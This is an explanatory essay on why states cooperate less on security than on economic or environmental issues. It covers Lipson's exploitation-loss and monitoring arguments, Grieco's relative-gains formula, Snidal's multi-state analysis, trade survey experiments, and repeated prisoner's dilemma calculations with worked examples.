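# Relative gains and why states cooperate less on security than on the environment

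## Relative gains and Lipson's comparison of economic and security cooperation

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and over the next few years they strengthened it to phase those chemicals out. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified it, according to an essay on climate diplomacy from SDAFA. The two governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons since 1969 but had achieved less. Their 1972 agreements capped some missile launchers and restricted missile defences. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear arms. The treaty they signed in December 1987 abolished one class of missile but did not limit long-range arsenals.

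Scholars of international relations have two explanations for why states cooperate more in some areas than in others, and readers often confuse them. One comes from realists, who explain state behaviour by power and the need to survive. They hold that a state considers both its absolute gains, meaning what it gets compared with having no agreement, and its relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with what another state gets. A smaller share is dangerous when gains can be turned into military power. The other explanation, from the political scientist Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), concerns cheating. A state that keeps a security agreement while its partner breaks it can lose a great deal very quickly, and it may have trouble finding out what the partner is doing.

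### Anarchy and two games

Both explanations start from anarchy, which in this field means the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements, rather than chaos. Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that arms control and tariff truces happen under anarchy, as well as arms races and trade wars. But under anarchy no state can guarantee its promises. A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, but a state that breaks a treaty answers only to other states. Even a government that sincerely wants to keep the peace cannot bind its successors, as Robert Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

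Theorists usually describe the resulting problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that two states, A and B, have agreed to limit their warships, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement or cheat. The table shows how each state ranks the four outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first and B's second.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
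|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A cheats** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets its second-best outcome by keeping it too and its best by cheating. If B cheats, A gets its worst outcome by keeping the agreement and its third-best by cheating. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both cheat and get their third-best outcome (3), although both would have preferred the second-best (2), which they could have had by keeping the agreement. Lipson notes that this is the only two-player game in which each side has a move that is best whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than they need be when they make those moves.

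Officials sometimes reason this way in writing. Jervis reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line to Seistan, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum therefore recommended building. Jervis remarks that the analysis was strongly biased because it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

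Without knowing how the British ranked the missing cell, one also cannot tell which game they thought they were in. If they most wanted to build while Russia held back, it was a prisoner's dilemma. If they most wanted nobody to build, it was an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Swapping the 1s and 2s in the table above gives the assurance game.

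The usual illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis uses as his starting point. If a group of hunters all stay at their posts, they can trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody has a motive to betray the group. The hunt can still fail, because one hunter may doubt that another understands the plan or can resist a passing rabbit. Voicing that doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others reason to think the doubter will leave.

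In an assurance game, a treaty mostly has to reassure each state that the other will cooperate. Inspections or early visible steps may be enough, because a state that trusts its partner has no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help, because a state can gain by cheating a partner that trusts it, so something has to change the payoffs. Jervis lists four ways to do this: increasing the gains from mutual cooperation, reducing the losses from cooperating alone, reducing the gains from cheating, or increasing the losses when neither side cooperates.

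### Realists and institutionalists

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states live under anarchy and try above all to survive, so an insecure state offered a mutually beneficial deal has to ask which side will benefit more. Joseph Grieco built on this in a 1988 article, which Robert Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) quotes at length and then criticises. Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists" whose basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. In his view, a state will therefore reject or leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it thinks its partners are gaining more. He expressed this in a formula with a coefficient for how sensitive a state is to gaps in gains.

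The claim is hard to accept when stated that strongly. Lieshout objects that Grieco forgot to ask what happens if the state refuses to cooperate. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will sign an alliance even if it resents that the ally gets far more out of it. Duncan Snidal also found in 1991 that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but considerably less once more than two are competing. Neither point refutes the realist argument, but they suggest that it fits a pair of rivals much better than a conference of a hundred governments.

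Institutionalists accept most realist assumptions, including that states are self-interested, but argue that rules and institutions let states cooperate under anarchy. Much of their case rests on states interacting repeatedly. In *The evolution of cooperation* (first published in 1984), Robert Axelrod (2006) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, partly by running computer tournaments between strategies. The most robust strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player using it never cheats first, punishes cheating at once, and forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again.

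This works only if the players care enough about later rounds, a condition Axelrod calls the shadow of the future. In a single-round game, cheating is again the best move because no punishment can follow. Axelrod found that when players care enough about the future, even a small cluster who reciprocate can establish itself among others who mostly do not.

In *The demand for international regimes*, Robert Keohane argued that states create regimes, meaning shared sets of rules and procedures for an issue, because regimes provide information and make agreements easier to reach. On this view, the absence of a world government still matters, but regimes can do part of what a government would do, such as letting each state know what the others are doing.

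Realists were not persuaded, and the two sides sometimes argued about why governments bother with institutions at all. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would put resources into expanding international institutions if those institutions had no real effect. By their account, the realist John Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and so find institutionalist ideas more congenial. This answer is weak because it implies that governments have repeatedly funded something useless because of the theories they prefer. A better realist reply would be that strong states fund institutions that serve their own interests. This is often true, and institutionalists need not deny it.

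### What Lipson argued

Like other institutionalists, Lipson was interested in rules and reciprocity, but he noticed that their account worked much better in some fields than in others. He opens the article with a remark by the philosopher Brian Barry that in economic matters especially "there is a good deal of room for stable expectations". In 1984, trade and finance had dense sets of rules that states mostly followed, while military affairs had little of the kind. Both fields were subject to the same anarchy, so anarchy cannot explain the difference between them. In a footnote, Lipson calls it misleading to stress anarchy exclusively, "since anarchy and extensive cooperation coexist in international economics."

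Lipson gave two reasons for the difference. The first is the exploitation loss, the immediate and potentially grave loss a state suffers when it keeps an agreement and its partner breaks it. Suppose a country lowers its tariffs and its trading partner quietly does not. Some of its firms lose business, but it can put the tariffs back the next year. A country that scraps its missiles while a rival hides some may not survive long enough to respond. Tit for tat is supposed to keep cooperation stable through the threat of retaliation, so it fails when a loss is big enough to prevent retaliation.

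Lipson took part of this from Jervis, who describes the best situation for cooperation as one where being cheated does little harm but a lasting breakdown would do a lot. Lipson thinks such situations are more common "in economic issues" than in security. This is a broad judgment, and he recognizes that economics can also bring nasty surprises. The most notable exception he names came on August 15, 1971, when the United States suspended the conversion of dollars into gold.

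People can also disagree about how large an exploitation loss would be. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

Lipson's second reason is the risk of poor monitoring. He calls the difficulty of checking compliance a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation and gives the example of SALT II, whose opponents emphasized this problem. Compliance was hard to check partly because of the weapons themselves, partly because of the treaty's wording, and partly because technical surveillance was limited and neither side would allow inspectors on its soil. Economic agreements have this problem too. Countries can keep out imports with product standards and paperwork, which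 are much less conspicuous than a tariff. Lipson considers making such barriers more visible to foreign producers a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round of trade talks. The difference between the two fields is therefore one of degree, and it can shrink when monitoring improves.

Neither of Lipson's reasons is about relative gains. Lipson worries that a partner will break the agreement, whereas realists such as Grieco worry even if everyone keeps it, because a partner who gains more may use those gains to become stronger. An agreement can raise one worry without the other. For example, an arms treaty might benefit two rivals equally but leave each exposed to a hidden breach that could be fatal. Both rivals would then have a very good reason to refuse, but it would be Lipson's reason rather than Grieco's. In a trade deal, one side might earn three times as much as the other, while any breach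 would be discovered within days and do little damage. Lipson would expect no special difficulty with this deal, but Grieco would expect the side earning less to hesitate.

In practice the two often occur together. A state that disarms alone is both worse off than before and weaker than its rival, which is one reason the arguments are hard to tell apart in the historical record. Lipson was aware of the competitive side of security, and cites Martin Shubik's work on games of status, in which players care about their rank. How students encounter the article may also have added to the confusion. David Baldwin (1993) reprinted it in *Neorealism and neoliberalism* alongside Grieco's critique and other papers from the relative-gains debate, where it is easy to read as one more contribution to that debate.

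### From economics to the environment

Lipson compared security with economics. He did not discuss the environment, and there was no ozone treaty in 1984. The claim that states cooperate less on security than on the environment extends his argument and needs its own support. Someone making that claim would have to show that a state loses relatively little, or loses it slowly, when it is the only one to keep an environmental agreement, and that it can find out reasonably well whether others are complying. Whether these conditions hold may depend on the pollutant.

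The first case is the ozone regime, made up of the 1985 Vienna Convention, the 1987 Montreal Protocol and their amendments. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise harm people, animals and crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foams, rise into that layer and break the ozone down. The Vienna Convention committed its members to research and general cooperation but set no cuts. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments from 1990 onwards turned the halving into a phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The protocol came into force in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined it. David Kelleher, who writes on the domestic politics behind international agreements,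 notes that its design of a general framework followed by a specific protocol became the model for the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

The ozone regime's record seems to confirm Lipson's argument when compared with the arms treaties of the same years, but it could have other causes. Perhaps CFCs were cheap to replace. The comparison also leaves open whether security differs because of the rival's gains, the danger of being cheated, the difficulty of checking, or some mixture that varies from case to case. Even if the argument is right about security, the ozone regime may not have succeeded for the reasons it implies. Artificial intelligence raises a further question because it is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civil and military uses. It is unclear which parts of AI policy states would treat as they treated CFCs and which as they treated missiles.

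## How caring about a rival's gains changes a bargain

A state that minds its partner's gains will reject some deals that would benefit both. How many it rejects depends on how much it minds and how many other states it is watching at the same time. Grieco's formula expresses how much a state minds as a number, and much later work on relative gains either corrects the formula or is aimed at measuring what it describes.

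### Grieco's formula

The formula comes from *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), in which Grieco argued that institutionalists had misread the realist account of anarchy and so misunderstood why it discourages cooperation. With simpler letters than his, it reads:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff from an arrangement, and W is its partner's. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs, and U is the arrangement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. A state with a k of zero considers only its own payoff. For any other state, U falls when the gap favours the partner and rises when it favours the state itself.

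Suppose a deal would bring A 3 and B 5, and both get 0 without it. If A's k is ½, the deal is worth 3 − ½ × 2 = 2 to A, which accepts. If A's k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and A gives up a benefit of 3 to deny B its 5. With two states, A refuses whenever B gains more than (1 + k)/k times as much as A does. This limit is three times A's gain when k is ½, twice when k is 1, and 1.25 times when k is 4.

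Grieco thought that k was above zero even between allies and that it rose as relations between two states came closer to war. He expected k to be higher towards a long-term adversary than towards an old ally, and higher on security than on economic issues. He also expected it to be higher for a state whose relative power was declining, and for a state bargaining over something that its partner could easily turn into capabilities, especially capabilities useful in other fields.

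This list includes the realist version of the claim that states cooperate less on security, but as an assumption about k. The items on the list tend to occur together, because security negotiations often take place between adversaries and concern things that can be converted into power. When only some of them are present, it is unclear which matters most. For example, sharing a radar network is a security issue, but two allies who do so have little reason to fear each other's gains. Selling machine tools to an adversary is trade, but it may still be worrying.

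The formula is less strict than Grieco's verbal rule. Lieshout works through a case in which one state expects 25 units from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. By the verbal rule, the first state should refuse because its partner gains more. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should barely accept. Lieshout counts this as a defect, since Grieco meant k to make cooperation harder. But the formula arguably states the realist view better, because a state that weighs both the gap and its own gain is much more plausible than one that rejects every deal in which it gains less.

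### From an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma

Sensitivity to gaps can also change what kind of game two states are playing. In one assurance game, each state gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. The table shows the result of applying Grieco's formula to each outcome.

| Outcome for a state | Own payoff (V) | Partner's payoff (W) | Value (U) | U at k = ¼ | U at k = 1 |
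|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It cheats a cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2k | 3.5 | 5 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates and its partner cheats | 1 | 3 | 1 − 2k | 0.5 | −1 |

The values of mutual cooperation and mutual cheating don't depend on k, because neither produces a gap. Cheating a cooperator produces a gap of 2 in the cheater's favour, so its value rises from 3 to 3 + 2k. At k = ½ it reaches 4, the value of mutual cooperation. When k is above ½, a state does better by cheating even if the other cooperates, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

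Cooperation becomes harder well before k reaches ½, though. With these payoffs, a state will cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above ½ + k. A state that ignores gaps will cooperate if it thinks its partner is slightly more likely than not to do so. At k = ¼ it has to be more than 75% sure, and as k approaches ½ it has to be practically certain. So a moderate concern about gaps doesn't change the type of game, but it means that quite small doubts can prevent cooperation.

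When k is above ½, states can still cooperate if they interact repeatedly, as Axelrod's work on the shadow of the future would suggest. Suppose that each state stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, and that it values each round at a fraction w of the one before. Cooperation then holds only if w is at least (2k − 1)/(2k + 1). This minimum rises from one third at k = 1 to seven ninths at k = 4, so states that care more about gaps must also care more about the future to keep cooperating.

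The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma because the cheater values getting ahead, which adds 2k to the payoff from cheating. Yet Grieco called states defensive positionalists, which suggests that they fear falling behind. If states disliked being behind but put no value on being ahead, cheating a cooperator would be worth 3 at every k, and the game would never become a prisoner's dilemma. Being cheated would still hurt more as k rose, so each state would need more confidence that the other would cooperate, over 75% at k = 1 and over 90% at k = 4. But enough reassurance would always work. The bleaker conclusion, that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, requires states that want an advantage over others, either for its own sake or for what they could do with it.

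### More than two states

Grieco's formula includes only one partner. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, asked what happens when a state has several rivals. He found that when there are only two states, relative gains give realists a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But relative gains matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

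A simple version shows why numbers make a difference. Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k does not change which outcomes a state prefers, and it leaves

U = V − rW, where r = k/(1 + k).

The state now values its own payoff minus a fraction r of its partner's. This fraction is 0 if the state ignores its partner's payoff and approaches 1 as the state comes to care only about the gap between their payoffs. In the assurance game, the tipping point of k = ½ becomes r = ⅓.

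Now suppose the state has several equally worrying rivals and spreads r evenly over them. With n states, each of its n − 1 rivals gets a weight of r/(n − 1). An assurance game with one of them becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when that rival's weight passes ⅓. With three states, r has to be above ⅔, which in Grieco's terms means a k of more than 2. With four states, r would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so even a state that cared only about its relative position would still be playing an assurance game.

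These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen here, but adding states has an effect in the same direction as in Snidal's result. The effect is easiest to understand in the extreme case where a state cares only about gaps. Suppose again that a deal brings A 3 and B 5. If there are no other states, A falls behind by 2 and refuses. If there is a third state, C, which gets nothing from the deal, A's rivals gain 2.5 on average. That is less than A's own 3, so A accepts. It loses 2 relative to B but gains 3 relative to C. A may also accept because B could otherwise make the same deal with C.

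Much depends on the assumption that a state spreads its concern evenly across its rivals. A government may have well over a hundred potential rivals but worry about only one. If it puts 80% of its concern on a single adversary, the assurance game tips at r = 5/12, not far above the two-state figure of ⅓, however many other countries exist. Snidal allows for something like this when he says that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation where a small number of states are the most central, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War.

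The calculation also assumes that only two states share the gains from the deal. In a treaty that everyone joins, all of a state's rivals gain, and their weights again add up to r. A state that expects to gain far less than the average member then has as much reason to object as it would in a deal with a single partner. Having many members still makes cooperation easier, but to a lesser degree, because a member that falls behind one rival will often gain on another.

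### The 1993 exchange and side payments

Grieco rejected Snidal's result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a three-way exchange with Robert Powell and Snidal, objecting that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his model and added a proof that his main result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

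The assurance game above shows why a realist might be suspicious of such models. Its two states gain equally when both cooperate, so a gap in gains appears only when one cheats. But Grieco was worried about the gap between states that both keep their word. Suppose that mutual cooperation brings A 4 and B 8, while mutual cheating brings each of them 2. If k is above ½, A prefers mutual cheating to mutual cooperation. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because A does not want the agreement even if B is certain to comply, which makes inspections and threats of retaliation pointless.

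Extra rivals weaken this effect too. A turns against the agreement when the weight it gives B exceeds ⅓, so if A spreads its concern evenly among its rivals, the thresholds for r are again ⅓, ⅔ and 1 for two, three and four states. In this example at least, the fading that Snidal described comes from how the state spreads its concern, not from an equal division of the gains, so a realist would do better to challenge the assumption of an even spread.

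Powell's part in the exchange was more conciliatory. In his model, states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, such as whether force is a viable option, rather than because they value being ahead for its own sake. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what different assumptions about preferences and constraints are useful for. He and Snidal both hoped for a theory that drew on both realism and institutionalism and paid attention to context.

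If unequal gains are the obstacle, the state that gains more could compensate the other. In the example with payoffs of 4 and 8, B could hand over 2, leaving each with 6. A much smaller transfer would often be enough. At k = 1, A accepts once B hands over just over ⅔, which leaves B with more than 7. Two states with Grieco's preferences can always find an acceptable division of any deal that offers them a joint gain, whatever their k, because they can split the total equally. In theory, then, relative gains can block an agreement between two states only if something prevents compensation.

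Paying the state that gains less may not be enough to secure a bargain. The governments may not know in advance which of them will gain more. The payment may be in money while the rival's gain is in military capability, and a government that fears for its survival may not think the two comparable. The payments may also stop after a few years, when the recipient has already given up what it was being compensated for.

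The two governments also have to agree on the size of any side payment. James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. States do not want to lose the benefits of later rounds, but a state that expects to live with the terms for decades also has more reason to hold out for better ones. Side payments can thus turn a dispute about relative position into ordinary bargaining, which is easier to settle but can still take a very long time.

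### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco's main evidence came from trade. The Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, produced codes on non-tariff barriers, covering matters such as government purchasing, technical standards, subsidies and customs valuation. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), he compared how well the United States and the European Community worked together under the different codes during the 1980s.

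This was a sensible design because the Americans and Europeans were the parties to every code, expected to go on trading indefinitely, and could watch each other through similar committees. The conditions that institutionalists think favour cooperation were therefore much the same throughout, yet some codes worked reasonably well while others, including those on government purchasing and technical standards, ran into lasting disputes. Grieco argued that the Europeans feared the Americans would gain more from the troubled codes. He suggested that international institutions may come under strain, or even collapse, when gains and costs are not shared in a balanced way.

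The United States and most members of the Community were military allies, so Grieco was looking for relative-gains concerns where realists would expect them to be fairly weak. That makes his finding more impressive, if he read the motives correctly. But we can seldom tell from the history of a trade dispute why a government minds an unequal deal. A European official who complained that the Americans were getting more may have been worried about American power, or may have cared only about better terms for European firms, not relative gains, and mentioned the gap because it was a good argument.

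### Experiments on trade

Experiments can separate these motives more clearly because the researcher decides who gains what. In most of them, the participants are members of the public, whose views may differ from those of negotiators. Researchers also usually describe the gains in words, so the results do not give a value for k. The results can still show whether gaps in gains matter and to whom.

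David Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, tested whether individuals think as realists suppose. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, describe one of his experiments, with undergraduates at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia. He asked whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner, randomly assigned as Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Support was higher for agreements with Russia and Canada than for those with China and Japan.

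As Yeung and Quek point out, this measures the effect of the partner's identity, not the size of the gap, since every version of the question had the same lopsided gains. A realist would also have predicted a different ranking, because Japan was an American treaty ally and Russia was the successor to America's main military adversary. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competition. Rousseau concluded that the importance of relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that people often use other rules. Some aimed for equal outcomes, while others looked at relative gains when there was something to win but at absolute gains when they faced a loss.

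In a 2001 experiment that Yeung and Quek describe, Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied both the gap in gains and the hypothetical trading partner, which was an ally or an enemy and rich or poor. Americans supported trade restrictions most when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. This fits Grieco's view that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is higher when its partner is an adversary.

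*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017), seems at first to contradict the idea that people care about another country's gains. It reports a December 2013 survey of a national sample of 2,350 Americans. Each respondent considered a trade policy under which the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the reverse happened, or both gained. When Americans gained, average support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the partner also gained (2.78) or lost (2.74). Respondents cared a great deal about their own country, and only 22% favoured a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. But on average they seemed to give almost no weight to the partner's gains or losses, which implies a k of about zero.

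The average combined people with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, two to three months earlier. People below the median on this scale preferred the policy under which both countries gained jobs, while people above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner, as did the half of the sample who had said earlier that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's. In the formula, some Americans had a positive k, and others had a negative k because they liked the policy better when foreigners gained too. A government that answers to such a public could count a partner's gains for or against a policy, depending on which voters it listens to.

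Yeung and Quek suspected another reason for the flat average. A policy that puts foreigners out of work improves America's relative position, but it also hurts people, and the two effects may cancel out. They therefore tested unequal outcomes with and without harm to the partner. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they recruited 1,733 Americans through an online labour platform. Some read about a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries. Others read about a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. About half of each group also read that the partner's gain or loss would be significantly larger than America's gain. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X", and respondents rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

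| Policy and partner | Average support without the extra information | Average support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits, Country X | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits, Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both sides gained, respondents liked the policy less if the partner gained more, and the drop was larger for China than for Country X. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary people have a positive k in trade. The average respondent still leaned towards removing the limits after learning that China would gain significantly more, which suggests that k is not very large. The difference between the drops for China and Country X is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could plausibly explain it. Yeung and Quek found a clearer pattern among nationalists,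 who were especially sensitive to relative gains when the partner was China.

The last two rows count against Grieco's formula, at least as a description of citizens. Under the formula, support should have risen as the partner's losses grew, because those losses widened the gap in America's favour. Support fell instead, even when the partner was China during a trade war. Respondents did not want their country to get ahead by hurting foreigners badly. A minister facing a military rival may feel no such scruple, but these experiments cannot settle that.

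The formula may also be wrong to treat the gap between payoffs of 1 and 2 the same as the gap between 101 and 102. In *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics*, Mulford and Berejikian (2002) ran two experiments with the prisoner's dilemma and found that the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. If governments think similarly, a gap that would prevent a small deal might hardly matter in a large one.

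### Fairness as a rival explanation

People who object when a partner gains more may simply find the division unfair. The realist objection is instead about power, and what the partner could later do with its gains. Either concern would lower support for an unequal trade deal, so either could explain the drop in support that Yeung and Quek measured for removing import limits.

*Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2021) reports a national survey experiment on American attitudes to trade. It distinguishes equality, where both sides get the same, from equity, where each side gets what it deserves. It finds that Americans do not apply fairness impartially, and regard a deal as much more unfair when their own country comes off worse than when the partner does. *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (ProMarket 2026) describes a re-analysis of 2,674 white and Black respondents from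 the same experiment to test whether the two groups judge fairness in trade differently. A strategic concern about foreign power gives no obvious reason to expect a racial difference, since both groups face the same foreign rivals.

One-sided fairness is very hard to tell apart from realism, because someone who resents only the gaps that disadvantage their own country behaves almost exactly like a defensive positionalist. The two explanations do predict different behavior in some cases. People who object because of power should object more when the partner is dangerous, and more to gains in steel than to gains in cheese, regardless of who made the bigger concessions. People who object because of fairness should care a great deal about concessions and not about the partner's army.

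People who care about fairness are not always generous. According to *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020), people who value equality tend to support policies that advance joint gains, including free trade, whereas those who value equity tend to support policies that maximise relative gains, including protectionism, even after controlling for party and ideology. Negotiators who hear a demand for a fair deal therefore cannot tell from the word "fair" alone whether an even split would satisfy the people making it.

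### Trade evidence and security

The codes Grieco studied were about trade, and so were the experiments of Herrmann and colleagues, Mutz and Kim, Yeung and Quek, and Brutger and Rathbun. None of these studies compared security with another issue. Herrmann and colleagues came closest by making some partners enemies, but the subject was still trade, and Grieco's list treats the partner and the issue as separate influences on k. *What's Fair in International Politics?* covers several foreign policy issues, but it links people's ideas of fairness to the policies they support and does not measure how much a given gap bothers them on each issue. To test whether k is higher in security, a researcher would have to describe the same gap with the same partner twice, once in a trade negotiation and once in an arms negotiation.

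The belief that states care more about relative gains in security persists. Yeung and Quek write that this concern can be less salient in economics than in security, and they cite Lipson's 1984 article, although Lipson gave different reasons.

An experiment on arms control would also face a difficulty that trade experiments largely avoid. In trade, a state's own payoff is something like income or jobs, and researchers can sensibly ask how much a partner's gain detracts from it. In arms control, the payoff is safety, which already depends on what the rival has. A hundred missiles protect a state much less against a rival with a thousand than against a rival with ten. A negotiator who keeps comparing the two arsenals may therefore have a k of zero and only be trying to work out V, the state's own payoff.

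## The cost of being cheated and the difficulty of checking

A state that doesn't care how much its rival gains can still have good reasons to refuse an arms agreement. Lipson gave two, which are how much the state would lose if its rival cheated and how hard it is to monitor the rival. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these obstruct cooperation in different ways.

In each round, a state gets T = 5 if it cheats a cooperating partner, R = 3 if both cooperate, P = 1 if both cheat, and S if it cooperates while its partner cheats. S can be any number below 1. Each state counts only its own payoffs and values each round 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each cooperates until it discovers that the other has cheated, and cheats from then on.

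### How long cheating can stay hidden

If both states cooperate for ever, each gets 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Now suppose that one of them cheats and that the other discovers this after a detection lag of L rounds. The cheater gets 5 a round until then and 1 a round afterwards, so cheating is worth

50 × (1 − 0.9^L) + 10 × 0.9^L = 50 − 40 × 0.9^L.

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if this is no more than 30, which requires 0.9^L to be at least ½. For any payoffs, the condition is

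0.9^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so a lag of six rounds meets the condition but a lag of seven does not. Cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-round lag and 30.9 with a seven-round lag.

The limit of six rounds, or six years if a round lasts a year, assumes that the victim never cooperates again. If the victim will eventually cooperate again, it has to withhold cooperation for at least two rounds to deter cheating that it discovers after one round, and for at least 21 rounds to deter cheating that it discovers after six. Few governments could credibly promise to punish cheating for two decades. The limit also assumes a modest temptation to cheat, with T at 5. When T is 10, retaliation deters cheating only if the victim discovers it within two rounds, and when T is above 21, even a lag of one round is too long.

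### How much trust cooperation needs

S does not appear in the condition above because a state deciding whether to cheat a faithful partner compares only T, R and P. The partner's loss does not affect that choice. S matters when a state doubts that its partner will cooperate.

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its partner reciprocates, and otherwise the partner always cheats. Each side discovers cheating after one round. The table shows what the state can expect over the whole game.

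| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until cheated** | 30 | S + 9 |
| **Cheat from the start** | 14 | 10 |

The 9 is what a state gets from mutual cheating from the second round onwards. Cooperating pays if

30p + (S + 9)(1 − p) ≥ 14p + 10(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ (1 − S)/(17 − S).

At S = 0, the state needs p of at least 1/17, or about 6%. It risks losing 1 for the chance of gaining 16, so it should try cooperating even with a partner it thinks is very probably dishonest. At S = −10 it needs 41%, and at S = −100 it needs 101/117, or about 86%. The partner's temptation to cheat is the same in all three cases. A government may therefore be right to refuse an agreement that its partner intends to keep, because it cannot be sure enough of that intention.

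Slow detection makes this worse, because a trusting state suffers the loss several times before it notices. With a lag of three rounds on both sides, the confidence needed rises to 23% at S = 0 and 97% at S = −100. With a lag of six, it rises to 79% and more than 99%. Better monitoring therefore makes cheating less attractive to the partner and limits the damage if the partner cheats anyway.

All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for students of international relations, objects that the game no longer applies if one player can destroy the other, because there is no second round. This is correct, and the game can be adjusted for it. If a breach has a probability h of leaving the victim unable to respond, after which the cheater collects 5 a round forever, then cheating is worth 14 + 36h even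 when detection takes only one round. This exceeds 30 once h is above 4/9. A very large exploitation loss can therefore undermine deterrence as well as raise the amount of trust required.

### Which payoffs make cooperation easier

Jervis had listed the changes in payoffs that favour cooperation six years before Lipson's article. In this game, they have quite different effects.

| Payoffs | Longest lag that retaliation can cover | Confidence needed with a one-round lag |
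|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 6 rounds | 6% |
| Mutual cooperation is better (R = 4) | 13 rounds | 4% |
| Cheating is more tempting (T = 10) | 2 rounds | 8% |
| Mutual cheating is worse (P = 0.5) | 7 rounds | 2% |
| Being cheated is worse (S = −100) | 6 rounds | 86% |

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited does most to drive states into conflict. When being exploited would do a state little harm, it can wait to see what the other does before responding. He illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Both faced the same anarchy, but misplaced trust was far more dangerous for Austria. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong powers all around it and would be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear. It therefore wanted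 the great powers to regulate most disputes closely, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

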